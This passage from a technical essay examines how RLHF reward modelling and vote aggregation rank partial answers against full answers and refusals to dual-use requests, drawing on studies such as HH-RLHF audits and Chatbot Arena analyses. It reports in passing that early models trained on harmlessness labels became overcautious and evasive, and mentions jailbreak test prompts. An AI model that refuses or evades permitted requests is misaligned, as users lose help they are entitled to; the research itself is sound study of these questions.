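The partial answer gets the same share against the refusal, so it beats both extremes if $m$ is larger than $d$ and loses to both if $d$ is larger. If 10% put it first and 5% put it last, it wins each contest with 52.5%. If those figures are swapped, it loses each with 47.5%, and it ranks last under both Borda and Copeland provided the population as a whole is evenly divided between the extremes.

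A small minority can therefore decide whether the partial answer ranks first or last. The Bradley–Terry scores barely change, however, with the partial answer 0.10 above the extremes in one case and 0.10 below them in the other.

Single-peakedness matters just as much in the 45/40/15 example. If the 15% put the partial answer last instead of first, it loses 40% to 60% against the full answer and 45% to 55% against the refusal. Barbaro shows that in profiles of this kind the middle option cannot win under plurality, Condorcet or Borda.

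One reason someone might prefer either a full answer or a refusal to a partial answer is that some tasks are useless when half done. A user who needs every step of a procedure gets little from a general description of it, while after a plain refusal they would at least know to look elsewhere. They might also act on the partial answer without realizing it is incomplete.

Someone worried about harm could reach the same ranking for a different reason. In Uppaal and colleagues' study, high-level answers were graded no safer than direct ones. An annotator who thinks a high-level answer is as dangerous as a direct one, but less useful, will rank it below the direct one. If they would prefer a refusal to either, they will rank the high-level answer last.

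A partial answer may also put people off for reasons unrelated to how much it reveals. Kurella and Barbaro expect moderate politicians to usually be consensus candidates, but accept that a moderate leader's personality can still divide voters. A chatbot's moralizing tone might have a similar effect, and a developer could fix that without changing how far the model complies.

It is hard to say how common such rankings are. Zheng and colleagues' ratings suggest that most people do not put partial compliance below a refusal. But an average rating can hide a minority who do, and in an evenly divided population that minority could decide the outcome. Estimating $m$ and $d$ would require the same people to rank a full answer, a partial answer and a refusal to the same request.

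### How people feel about half-measures

A partial answer can lose even if nobody ranks it last. The examples above assume that people always choose the response they rank higher. Under that assumption, the exact shape of people's preference curves does not affect Black's result, as Vlek (2009) points out in *Duncan Black*. The shape does matter if choices are noisy, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, because people then make more mistakes when they care less about the difference.

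In a simple example, the full answer is at 0 on a scale, the refusal is at 1 and the partial answer is halfway between them. Half the annotators want the full answer and half want the refusal. Each annotator's dissatisfaction with a response depends on its distance from their favorite. The probability that they choose one response over another is the logistic function of how much less dissatisfied they are with it. Without noise, every comparison would split 50–50.

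Suppose dissatisfaction grows with the square of distance. Annotators who want a full answer then have a dissatisfaction of 0 with the full answer, 0.25 with the partial answer and 1 with the refusal. When they compare the partial answer with the full answer, the logistic rule gives the partial answer a 44% chance. Annotators who want a refusal have a dissatisfaction of 1 with the full answer and 0.25 with the partial one, so they choose the partial answer 68% of the time. The average is 56%. The result changes if dissatisfaction grows in a different way:

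| Dissatisfaction grows with | Dissatisfaction with the partial answer | Chosen over the full answer by those who want a full answer | Chosen over the full answer by those who want a refusal | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 0.25 | 44% | 68% | 56% |
| Distance | 0.50 | 38% | 62% | 50% |
| Square root of distance | 0.71 | 33% | 57% | 45% |

By symmetry, the partial answer does equally well against the refusal. Bradley–Terry training would therefore rank it first in the squared case, 0.24 above the extremes, and last in the square-root case, 0.19 below them. Each person's ranking of the answers is the same in all three rows.

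The two groups may also feel differently about the partial answer. Let $h_1$ be the dissatisfaction with it among people who want a full answer, and $h_2$ the dissatisfaction among people who want a refusal, where 1 is how much each group dislikes the opposite extreme. The partial answer beats the full answer if

$$\sigma(-h_1) + \sigma(1 - h_2) > 1$$

Because $\sigma(-h_1) = 1 - \sigma(h_1)$, this is equivalent to $1 - h_2 > h_1$, or $h_1 + h_2 < 1$. The partial answer beats the refusal under the same condition, so it wins if people find it, on average, less than half as bad as the opposite extreme.

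The result changes little if the partial answer isn't exactly halfway. Zheng and colleagues' participants placed it about a third of the way from full compliance to direct refusal. At that position, its win rate against each extreme is about 55% in the squared case, 50% in the linear case and 45–46% in the square-root case.

The partial answer can also win when annotators are unevenly split. With squared dissatisfaction, it beats the full answer until about 74% of annotators want the full answer, close to the 75% that Hatzivelkos's measure gives for $d = 2$. With square-root dissatisfaction, it cannot beat both extremes at any split.

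When a population is evenly split between two extremes, noisy comparisons rank the partial answer correctly by average satisfaction. Average dissatisfaction with either extreme is one half, so the partial answer should win exactly when average dissatisfaction with it is below one half. Noise helps because it lets the labels reflect how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

The gap between the fitted scores can still greatly understate the partial answer's advantage. Suppose everyone in the squared case feels ten times as strongly, with the same noise. The partial answer's advantage in average satisfaction rises from 0.25 to 2.5, but people now choose the response nearer their favorite almost every time, so the partial answer's share of the vote drops to 54% and its lead in the fitted scores drops to 0.15.

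*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) puts a limit on how much satisfaction can be lost by choosing the Borda winner when individual choices follow the logistic rule. The best response's average utility can exceed the Borda winner's by at most a factor of

$$\left(\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}\right)^2$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly utility affects choices relative to noise. The limit is about 1.17 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 25 when $\beta$ is 10. When people choose without noise, there is no limit at all.

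All of this requires annotators to make fewer errors when they care more. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' responses often do not reflect a real preference. If annotators made mistakes at a fixed rate, however strongly they felt, the partial answer would tie with both extremes in an evenly divided population, and the labels would not show how people feel about partial answers.

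Those feelings probably vary by request. A general explanation of how locks work may give a curious reader most of what they wanted, but it is little use to someone locked out of their home. If the curious reader's dissatisfaction with this partial answer is 0.2, it can still win when the dissatisfaction of people who want a refusal is 0.7. The locked-out person's dissatisfaction might be 0.9, and the partial answer would then lose to both extremes.

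## How the pool of compared responses changes the middle option's score

Most of the examples so far have used candidate pools with equal numbers of full answers, partial answers and refusals. Real pools are seldom this even, because developers usually fill them with samples from a language model, and a model that often refuses will produce many refusals. Because a Borda score is an average over the pool, changing how developers sample responses can change the scores even when people's preferences stay the same.

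### How refusals can decide between the other two

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* tested this by training a model on the five-annotator profile, in which three people rank the full answer first and two rank it last. The experiment used colors in place of the full answer, partial answer and refusal. The researchers simulated 2,048 comparisons, fitted a reward model to them and used it to train Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. When the data covered only full and partial answers, the trained model almost never gave the partial one. When the researchers added refusals, without changing how any annotator ranked the other two options, it gave the partial answer almost every time.

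The Borda formula shows how many refusals this takes. Let $q$ be the share of refusals in the pool. The partial answer's lead over the full answer is

$$(1-q)\left[P(\text{partial} \succ \text{full}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right] + q\left[P(\text{partial} \succ \text{refusal}) - P(\text{full} \succ \text{refusal})\right]$$

The first bracket is the head-to-head result between the partial and full answers. The second is how much more often the partial answer beats a refusal than the full answer does. In the five-annotator profile, the brackets are −0.1 and 0.4, so the partial answer's lead is $0.5q - 0.1$. It leads only when refusals make up more than a fifth of the pool.

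If annotators choose according to their rankings, the second bracket equals the share who rank the responses partial, refusal, full, minus the share who rank them full, refusal, partial. When nobody ranks the partial answer last, the second share is zero, so refusals in the pool can only help the partial answer against the full answer. By the same argument, full answers in the pool can only help it against refusals. A partial answer that nobody ranks last and that beats both extremes head-to-head therefore comes first whatever the mix of responses in the pool.

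The mix may also change during training. Suppose a developer starts with a pool that is one-third refusals, trains on the five-annotator profile, and then collects new comparisons of the trained model's responses. That model mostly gives partial answers. Once refusals fall below a fifth of the new pool, the full answer scores highest, and the second round of training starts to undo the first.

### Near-identical responses

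Language models tend to produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions in a pool reflects how developers sampled and filtered responses as much as what people prefer. Refusals are probably an extreme case, since short apologies are so similar to each other.

Suppose 80% of the pool consists of near-identical refusals, and full and partial answers make up 10% each. With the five annotators, the partial answer's Borda score is 0.89, the full answer's is 0.59 and the refusal's is 0.44. The partial answer scores highest, although 60% of annotators prefer the full answer to it. Only 2% of the comparisons are between a full and a partial answer, while 64% are between two refusals and provide almost no information.

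The same refusals can hurt the partial answer when the annotators have different preferences. Suppose three of the five annotators rank the partial answer first, the full answer second and the refusal last. The other two need a complete procedure, so they rank the full answer first, the refusal second and the partial answer last. The partial answer's lead over the full answer is then $0.1 - 0.5q$. When refusals make up 80% of the pool, the partial answer trails the full answer by 0.30, even though most annotators rank it first.

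In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that standard Bradley–Terry training is not robust to near-duplicates. A robust method would give two almost identical responses almost the same score, and adding one of them to the pool would barely change any other score. In their three-option counterexample, A beats B with 64% of the votes, B beats C with 64%, and C beats A with 55%. A has the highest Borda score, at 0.53, followed by B at 0.50 and C at 0.47. Adding an exact copy of C puts B first, with 0.53 to A's 0.51, because B beats C, while A loses to C.

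Procaccia and colleagues also tested the problem on text. GPT-4o mini wrote short descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance, then played three types of annotator with different interests. A reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons scored the romance descriptions highest. The researchers then built a second dataset that added restaurants, a topic that largely duplicated food, and a model trained on this dataset scored art highest. Each description appeared in only one comparison, as is typical of real preference data, so the problem does not depend on repeated comparisons of the same response. The experiment used only one prompt and simulated annotators, and the researchers say it does not show how common the problem is in practice.

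Their remedy is to give each response a weight $w(y)$, the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to $y$ than to any other response in the pool. Ten near-copies then divide roughly the weight that one of them would have had alone. The reweighted loss is

$$-\sum_{y,z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\log\sigma(r_y - r_z) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r_y^2$$

where the last term is a small penalty on large scores. Training with this loss ranks responses by a Borda score in which $w(z)$ replaces the frequency $D(z)$. Procaccia and colleagues prove that it is robust to near-duplicates if annotators value similar responses similarly. In the Paris experiment, adding the restaurant descriptions barely changed its scores.

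How a compromise response fares depends largely on how the developer measures distance. Suppose responses lie on a line from full compliance to refusal, with the partial answer a third of the way along, roughly where Zheng and colleagues' participants put it. The full answer then gets a weight of 1/6, the partial answer 1/2, and all the refusals together 1/3, however many there are. The refusals' combined weight is above the one-fifth threshold, so the partial answer wins in the five-annotator profile.

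Developers would more likely measure distance between *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's content. A full answer and the same answer with the key figures removed might have very similar embeddings, even if only the full answer is dangerous. The method could then treat the two as near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only for the chosen embedding and distance measure, so developers still have to decide which responses count as close.

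### When the pool has hardly any partial answers

A pool may contain few partial answers because the model that generated its responses rarely writes them. The formula for the lead doesn't include their frequency, so for a given share of refusals, scarcity alone doesn't push the partial answer above or below the full answer, though it does make the partial answer's score unreliable.

If partial answers make up 1% of the pool, about 2% of comparisons pair a partial answer with another kind of response. A dataset of 1,000 comparisons would include about 20 of these pairs, giving a margin of error of roughly 22 percentage points on the partial answer's win rate. That margin is too large to distinguish the earlier examples with squared and square-root dissatisfaction, which gave win rates of 56% and 45%. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 380 such pairs, in a dataset of about 19,000 comparisons.

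If the pool has no partial answers to dual-use requests, the training loss does not depend on their scores. The reward model's scores for them then depend on how it generalizes from other texts. If most of the incomplete answers in its training data are poor replies to harmless questions, it may also give low scores to incomplete answers to dual-use requests, even though no annotator expressed that preference.

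### The compromise effect

In all these cases, each annotator saw two responses, and the third option mattered only when training combined the labels. But seeing a third option can also change what people choose. In the *compromise effect*, an option tends to gain appeal when people see it between two extremes. Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2018), in *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions*, trace the effect to a 1989 paper by Simonson and list it among three major ways the available alternatives affect choice.

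For example, suppose people split evenly between a full and a partial answer. Another group sees the same two responses and a refusal, which 10% choose. If the refusal took votes equally from both, each would keep 45%. With a compromise effect, the split might be 55% for the partial answer and 35% for the full one. (These figures are hypothetical.)

The compromise effect and the Gemma experiment violate different versions of a principle called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. In voting theory, the principle requires a group's ranking of two options to depend only on how its members rank those two. The Gemma experiment violated this version even though every simulated annotator had a fixed ranking. In the study of individual choice, the principle requires the ratio between two options' chances of being chosen to stay the same regardless of which other options are available. The compromise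 effect violates this version, which the Bradley–Terry model assumes when it is extended to choices among three or more options.

An annotator who sees only two responses does not see either one between two extremes, so pairwise labels leave out whatever a partial answer would gain from the compromise effect. This undervalues the partial answer only if the gain reflects a real preference.

Showing annotators both extremes may help them judge a compromise response. An annotator who compares a partial answer only with a refusal may not notice what the partial answer leaves out. Seeing the full answer as well shows what the user has lost and what risk the model has avoided. But people may also pick the middle option because it is easy to defend, whatever it contains. A developer could then make almost any response look better by adding a more extreme one to the comparison.

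Chatbot users normally see one response, without the extremes. If a partial answer scores higher only when both extremes are visible beside it, the gain would do little for users, so there is a good case for leaving it out of the reward. Developers could test fairly cheaply whether the gain comes from what annotators learn by reading the extremes. If it does, it should persist when annotators read both extremes first and later judge the partial answer by itself.

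### Tests on chatbot votes

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its leaderboard gives each model a single Bradley–Terry score. If the Bradley–Terry assumptions are correct, the results of model A against model B and of B against model C determine how often A should beat C.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million votes and found that it fails for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as lopsided as the scores predicted, relative to votes between unrelated models, which is enough to turn a predicted 70% into 76%. The multiplier was 1.26 for different sizes of one model and 1.12 for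 other models from the same company. This is probably because similar answers share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so voters compare them on the few details that differ.

The error hardly affected the order of the leaderboard, because most votes are between unrelated models. It could matter more for a full answer and a partial answer written in nearly the same words, since their scores might understate how strongly people prefer one to the other. Bakshi and colleagues hypothesize that the error extends to reward models. In a dataset of human judgments on summaries, pairs written by the same model were 1.17 times as decisive as predicted, but the effect was not clear in the training portion alone.

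Arena voters see only two answers, so Bakshi and colleagues used four LLM judges to test what happens with three. They tested for the *similarity effect*, in which a new option takes votes mainly from the option it most resembles. Across 138,400 judgments, they found a small effect. Adding a near-copy of one answer raised the log-odds of choosing the unrelated answer over the original by 0.10. When the researchers compared choices within each prompt, the average shift fell to 0.03 and was no longer clearly different from zero, though two of the four judges still showed the effect.

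*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) reports a different kind of failure in a smaller set of Arena votes, with 15,001 decisive votes among 32 models. The results contained more cyclic structure than chance would produce if each model had one fixed score (p = 0.008). The estimated excess was largest for coding prompts, which may take more attention to judge, but the paper does not claim to show that limited attention is the cause. Neither study tested whether an answer gains votes when it appears between two extremes.

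### Asking for the best of three

Showing annotators three or more responses would let developers study these effects, but fitting a reward model to the results in the standard way can make it less accurate. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. Simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of test choices correctly. When each query contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, the trained model's accuracy fell below 50%.

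This happened because the GPT-4 answers split the vote. Each received about 23% of the choices, while the single GPT-3.5 answer received 30%. The standard model assumes independence, so it scored the GPT-3.5 answer higher. Vote-splitting could lower a partial answer's score in the same way if queries often contained several versions of it.

In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) propose a model that avoids the independence assumption. It estimates how much people value each response on average and whether people who like one response tend to like another. They prove that these correlations can be learned from best-of-three choices but not from pairwise data.

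Suppose annotators compare a full answer, a partial answer, and a refusal. Half rank them in that order, and the other half rank them in the reverse order. The partial answer wins half its pairwise comparisons, but no annotator would choose it from all three. If annotators' opinions of the three responses were instead unrelated and equally favorable on average, the partial answer would still win half its comparisons, but a third of annotators would choose it from all three.

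The practical benefit is less certain. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested the method on preferences for sushi, jokes and films, and found only modest gains over the standard model. On the one dataset where every person had ranked every option, accuracy rose from 66% to 68%. The number of queries needed grows with the square of the number of responses, so a developer would probably have to group responses into types before using the method.

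Best-of-three choices could also help estimate how many people rank the partial answer last, without collecting full rankings. If a share $m$ of annotators choose it from all three responses, then

$$\text{share ranking it last} = 1 + m - P(\text{partial} \succ \text{full}) - P(\text{partial} \succ \text{refusal})$$

For example, if the partial answer wins 52.5% of its comparisons with each extreme, and 10% of people pick it when shown all three answers, then 5% rank it last. The pairwise comparisons and the three-way choice can come from different people, as long as they belong to the same population.

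The formula assumes that people's rankings don't change when they see a third response. If the compromise effect raised $m$ from 10% to 15%, the estimate would double to 10%, and the response would appear to have more opponents even though it had become more popular.

Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, offer a way to measure such effects. In their model, each option can raise or lower the appeal of every other option. They prove that these influences can be identified from choices among all the pairs and all the triples if there are at least four options in total, but not from choices among sets of a single size, such as pairs. A developer could therefore estimate how much a visible refusal adds to a partial answer's appeal by collecting both pairwise and three-way choices, and could reach four options by, for instance, including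 two different partial answers.

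## How labelling rules and majority votes treat partial answers

In the examples so far, annotators chose whichever response they preferred overall. Developers often ask annotators a narrower question, which can put partial answers at a disadvantage before anyone fits a reward model.

The best-documented case is HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless"), a public Anthropic dataset described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). For one part, crowdworkers asked a language model for help and picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. For the other, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response, which then counted as the rejected one. They did not say in either part which response struck the better balance.

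### Two questions and no overall verdict

Suppose the responses to a dual-use request are a full answer, a partial answer and a refusal. Annotators will usually rank them in that order on helpfulness and in the reverse order on harmlessness, so the partial answer comes second both times. If a developer pools equal numbers of the two kinds of label, the opposite rankings cancel out and the three responses tie. The labels would be the same even if every annotator thought the partial answer was best overall, because the developer didn't ask them for an overall ranking.

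The tie breaks if annotators see the partial answer as equal to one of the extremes on either question. The table below gives Borda scores for a pool with equal numbers of each response, assuming annotators who see two responses as equal pick each one half the time.

| How annotators see the partial answer | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the extremes on both questions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
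| As harmful as the full answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| As unhelpful as the refusal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| As helpful as the full answer | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| As harmless as the refusal | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The partial answer can therefore rank first or last, depending on small differences in how annotators see it. The second row is plausible, since Uppaal and colleagues' grader rated high-level answers unsafe about as often as direct ones.

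The reward model is not given the question the annotator answered, so the question is hidden context that training averages over. Some prompts reveal it more than others. *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit of HH-RLHF by Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), found that the helpfulness conversations covered subjects such as cooking, history and holidays, while the harmlessness conversations covered subjects such as digital piracy and alcohol. The only topic the two parts shared was general talk between user and assistant. Bai and colleagues suggest that their reward models may first identify which kind of data they are given and then score the response accordingly.

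A reward model that did this would penalize partial answers in the sense that it would never rank them first. The averaging probably matters most for dual-use requests, because they are harder to classify.

### What the harmlessness labels reward

Bai and colleagues recognized that their harmlessness question encouraged flat refusals. A reply such as "I can't answer that" probably earns a very good score and is easy for a model to learn. They wanted a more sophisticated model, which they called a "hostage negotiator", that would explain why a request is harmful and perhaps try to talk the user out of it. In the terms used earlier, its reply would be an explained refusal, possibly with some redirection.

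The data contained few examples of this because each conversation continued from the response the crowdworker had picked. In the red-teaming part, crowdworkers picked the more harmful response, so conversations got worse as they went on. Models could learn what to avoid from the labels after the first turn, but not what a good reply would look like.

Chehbouni and colleagues measured how few good replies there were. They read about 4,200 responses that had won a harmlessness comparison and sorted them into three groups:

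- **Acceptable (11.8%).** The model refused for safety reasons, or explained the harm and gave advice.
- **Unhelpful (44.5%).** The model produced nonsense, repeated the question, failed to understand it or asked for more information.
- **Harmful (43.7%).** The model gave a harmful response, but the alternative was worse.

A clarifying question could therefore win a harmlessness comparison simply because it wasn't an answer. More importantly, the winning responses included few good compromises for a reward model to learn from. This reflects a gap in the candidate pool as much as a flaw in the labelling question.

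At first, training on these labels produced overcautious models that recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, attributes the earlier assistant's evasiveness to crowdworkers who rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response instead of the worst. In early trials, a similar task had confused some crowdworkers, who made mistakes when they had to provoke harmful behavior and also pick the least harmful response.

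### A reward model trained on both kinds of label

The two sets of labels conflict so strongly that Bai and colleagues' reward models did significantly worse than chance on one set after training only on the other. Training on both sets largely solved this, especially for larger models. But Bai and colleagues measured success on each set separately, so their results don't show what happens when one request raises both concerns.

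To test such requests, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on the helpfulness labels, one on the harmlessness labels and one on both. They collected jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving a harmful response, and paired a safe response with a harmful one for each. They also checked how often each reward model agreed with annotators about helpfulness on ordinary requests.

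| Training labels | Scored the harmful response higher | Agreed with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model preferred the harmful response about a quarter of the time, close to the midpoint of the other two models' rates. Siththaranjan and colleagues explain this with the Borda result. A harmful response is often more "helpful" than a refusal, and averaging the two kinds of label can let enough helpfulness outweigh the harm.

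They also trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each response. With a single kind of label, the text of the response explained most of the variation in scores (89% for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness, in one version). With both kinds, it explained only 53%, which suggests that something outside the text was affecting the labels. Ranking responses by the low end of their range made the models trained on both kinds safer. In another version, this reduced the share of harmful responses preferred from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

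This is good evidence that pooling criteria changes which response wins, but we can learn little from it about compromises, because every test pair contained one safe response and one harmful one. The 25.1% would be the same whether the combined model scored a partial answer above both, between them or below both. Jailbreak prompts are also poorly suited to measuring the value of partial answers, since a refusal is often the right response to them. A more direct test would use dual-use requests and add a partial answer to each pair.

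### Pairs that divide annotators

Even when everyone answers the same question, annotators often disagree, and developers commonly take a majority vote before training, which replaces the Borda ranking with a Copeland one. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues studied what this does to reward models. They obtained the individual labels behind two datasets that had previously released only combined ones:

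- **MultiPref** has 10,000 pairs, each labelled by four people. They chose a response or declared a tie, and said whether their preference was slight or significant.
- **HelpSteer2** has 12,000 pairs, each labelled by three to five people. They rated each response from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a gap of one point as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

A pair counted as divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. Annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

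The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs to find the causes of disagreement, and a pair could have more than one. Length was the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Underspecified requests contributed to about a fifth of cases in each. In the MultiPref sample, 5% of pairs compared a compliant response with a refusal, and 20% compared two refusals. In HelpSteer2 the figures were 4% and zero. So in MultiPref, annotators disagreed more often about how a model should refuse than about whether it should. That may partly reflect how many pairs contained two refusals, but "refusal" is still too coarse a category for predicting what annotators will choose.

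Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on the majority labels and, separately, on every individual label. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average 79% chance of winning, compared with 67% for the model trained on individual labels. Training on majority labels also produced more decisive predictions on pairs that most annotators called a tie, with an average of 66% compared with 58%.

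Both models scored one response above the other nearly as decisively when annotators were divided as when they agreed. A model trained to directly predict HelpSteer2's ratings showed the same tendency, separating responses by 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they were divided and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie.

A small difference in scores should at least be a clue that people disagree, so the researchers tested whether it could identify the significantly divided pairs. They measured this with AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. A model that estimated both the average and the spread of opinion predicted individual choices about as well as the others, and its detection was better but still weak, at 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2.

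If people are split between a partial answer and a full one, an ordinary reward model will probably score one clearly higher than the other. This error can favor the partial answer, but either way it removes the near-tie in reward that would have let a KL-penalized policy keep producing both.

### How LLM judges treat refusals and clarifying questions

LLM judges often pick a winner where people disagree, even when they are allowed to declare a tie. With a standard judging prompt, Zhang and colleagues found that the judge picked a winner in 73.1% of MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed on one, 73.8% of pairs where they disagreed, and 42.6% of pairs they agreed were ties. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 64.6%, 57.3% and 51.9%.

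They then looked at divided pairs whose prompts came from Anthropic's red-teaming data. The first row below compares compliant responses with refusals. The other rows compare two refusals, only one of which has the listed feature.

| Feature of the response | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies fully | 68% | 18% | 13% |
| Criticizes the request or the user's values | 65% | 25% | 10% |
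| Encourages professional help | 77% | 12% | 12% |
| Suggests some other solution | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Clearly states that it cannot comply | 22% | 71% | 7% |

The judge favored compliance over refusal, but among refusals it favored those that offered the user something. Training on such a judge's choices would probably make a model give fewer flat refusals. It is unclear whether the model would shift to partial answers or all the way to full compliance, because the comparison had no category for partial compliance.

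The researchers had a judge score each response to underspecified requests by itself, out of 10. Responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. Both types avoid committing to a single reading of the request, so this gap is not a general bias against compromise. The judge gave higher scores to the type that answered the user immediately.

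The same pattern appeared in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge to score responses to real users' requests. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts that their model rated most divisive. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge preferred the compliant response every time. In six underspecified prompts, one model asked for clarification, and that response lost in five of them. Six is a very small sample, and the researchers chose the prompts because they were divisive. Still, a developer who tuned a model to do well on this benchmark would have a reason to stop it from asking for clarification.

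Better reasoning may not make judges more sensitive to disagreement. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that training models to reason through problems with checkable answers generally improved their performance but made them worse at predicting when annotators would disagree.

### Dropping ties and slight preferences

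Many labelling interfaces let annotators say how strong their preference is, but developers often discard this information. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common practice is to reduce every label to one chosen and one rejected response. Bai and colleagues also removed every comparison in which the crowdworker picked the weakest available preference, and weighted the rest equally.

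Dropping ties exaggerates the difference between responses. Suppose 100 annotators compare a partial answer with a full one. Fifty call it a tie, 30 prefer the partial answer and 20 prefer the full one. If each tie counts as half a win for both, the partial answer wins 55% of the comparisons and leads by 0.20 in Bradley–Terry scores. Without the ties, it wins 60% and leads by 0.41.

Dropping slight preferences can also reverse the result. If 60 annotators slightly prefer the partial answer because it is safer, and 40 strongly prefer the full answer because they need the details, the partial answer wins 60 to 40. Without the slight preferences, it loses 40 to 0. Dropping them can instead help the partial answer if a majority slightly prefers the full answer and a minority strongly objects to it. Giving strong preferences more weight has some merit, but deleting the slight ones is a crude way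 to do it.

Partial answers lie between the extremes, so comparisons that include one probably produce more ties and slight preferences than comparisons between a full answer and a refusal. Removing ties and slight preferences therefore makes partial answers rarer in the training data than in the original pool. It also makes a pair's frequency depend on which two responses are in it, which violates one of the conditions for the Borda theorem.

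### Models that use ties and margins

*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists three simple ways to handle ties: count a win for both sides, count half a win for each, or leave the tie out. Counting half a win for each matches the convention in the Borda score. Another option is to make a tie a third possible outcome. The best-known versions come from Rao and Kupper in 1967 and Davidson in 1970. In the Rao–Kupper model, a response wins outright only if its lead is large enough to overcome a threshold $\alpha$:

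$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B - \alpha), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(r_B - r_A - \alpha)$$

The remaining probability goes to a tie. If $\alpha$ is 0.7 and the scores are equal, a win for A, a win for B and a tie are about equally likely. If A's score is 2 higher, A wins 79% of the time, ties 15% and loses 6%. Davidson's model makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of A's and B's chances of winning. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts both models for DPO. In both, a tie is evidence that the two responses deserve similar scores.

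This restores the information that a pair was close, but the scores still don't distinguish annotators who are indifferent from annotators who are evenly split. The difference is visible in the raw data, since divided annotators rarely declare ties, but a single score per response can't represent it.

Evidence that these models help is limited. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from modelling ties, but its experiments used no human-labelled preference data with ties. In the comparison of machine-learning algorithms, the researchers were surprised that the simple methods fitted the data better than Davidson's model. This result may not hold for preferences between chatbot responses.

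A *margin* uses the strength of a preference directly. It requires the chosen response to lead by a set amount $m$, which is larger for stronger preferences:

$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma\left(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m\right)$$

One version that Meta tested for *Llama 2* (2023) set the margin $m$ to 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better" or "unsure". Suppose 55% of annotators find a partial answer slightly better than a full one, and 45% find the full answer significantly better. Training without margins scores the partial answer 0.20 higher, but with these margins the full answer scores 0.21 higher. If instead 45% found the partial answer significantly better and 55% found the full answer slightly better, the partial answer would score higher despite losing the vote. Margins can therefore keep training from undervaluing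 a compromise that some people badly want and others only mildly dislike.

In practice, margins may also pull scores apart. *Llama 2* reports that margins improved accuracy when one response was clearly better, but also produced more extreme scores, in a "binary split pattern". Larger margins made the split more pronounced. This could hurt responses in the middle, although the paper does not report which responses moved to which end. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvement diminished as the models grew.

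Using fixed margins also assumes that all annotators mean the same thing by "slightly". *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) instead calculates the strength of each preference and sets the margin accordingly, which improved accuracy mainly on easily distinguished pairs. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses judgments about which of two preferences is stronger. For example, an annotator might prefer a partial answer over a refusal more strongly than a full answer over a partial one. Such judgments would show which extreme the partial answer is closer to, which a plain ranking cannot show.

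### What the labels are supposed to measure

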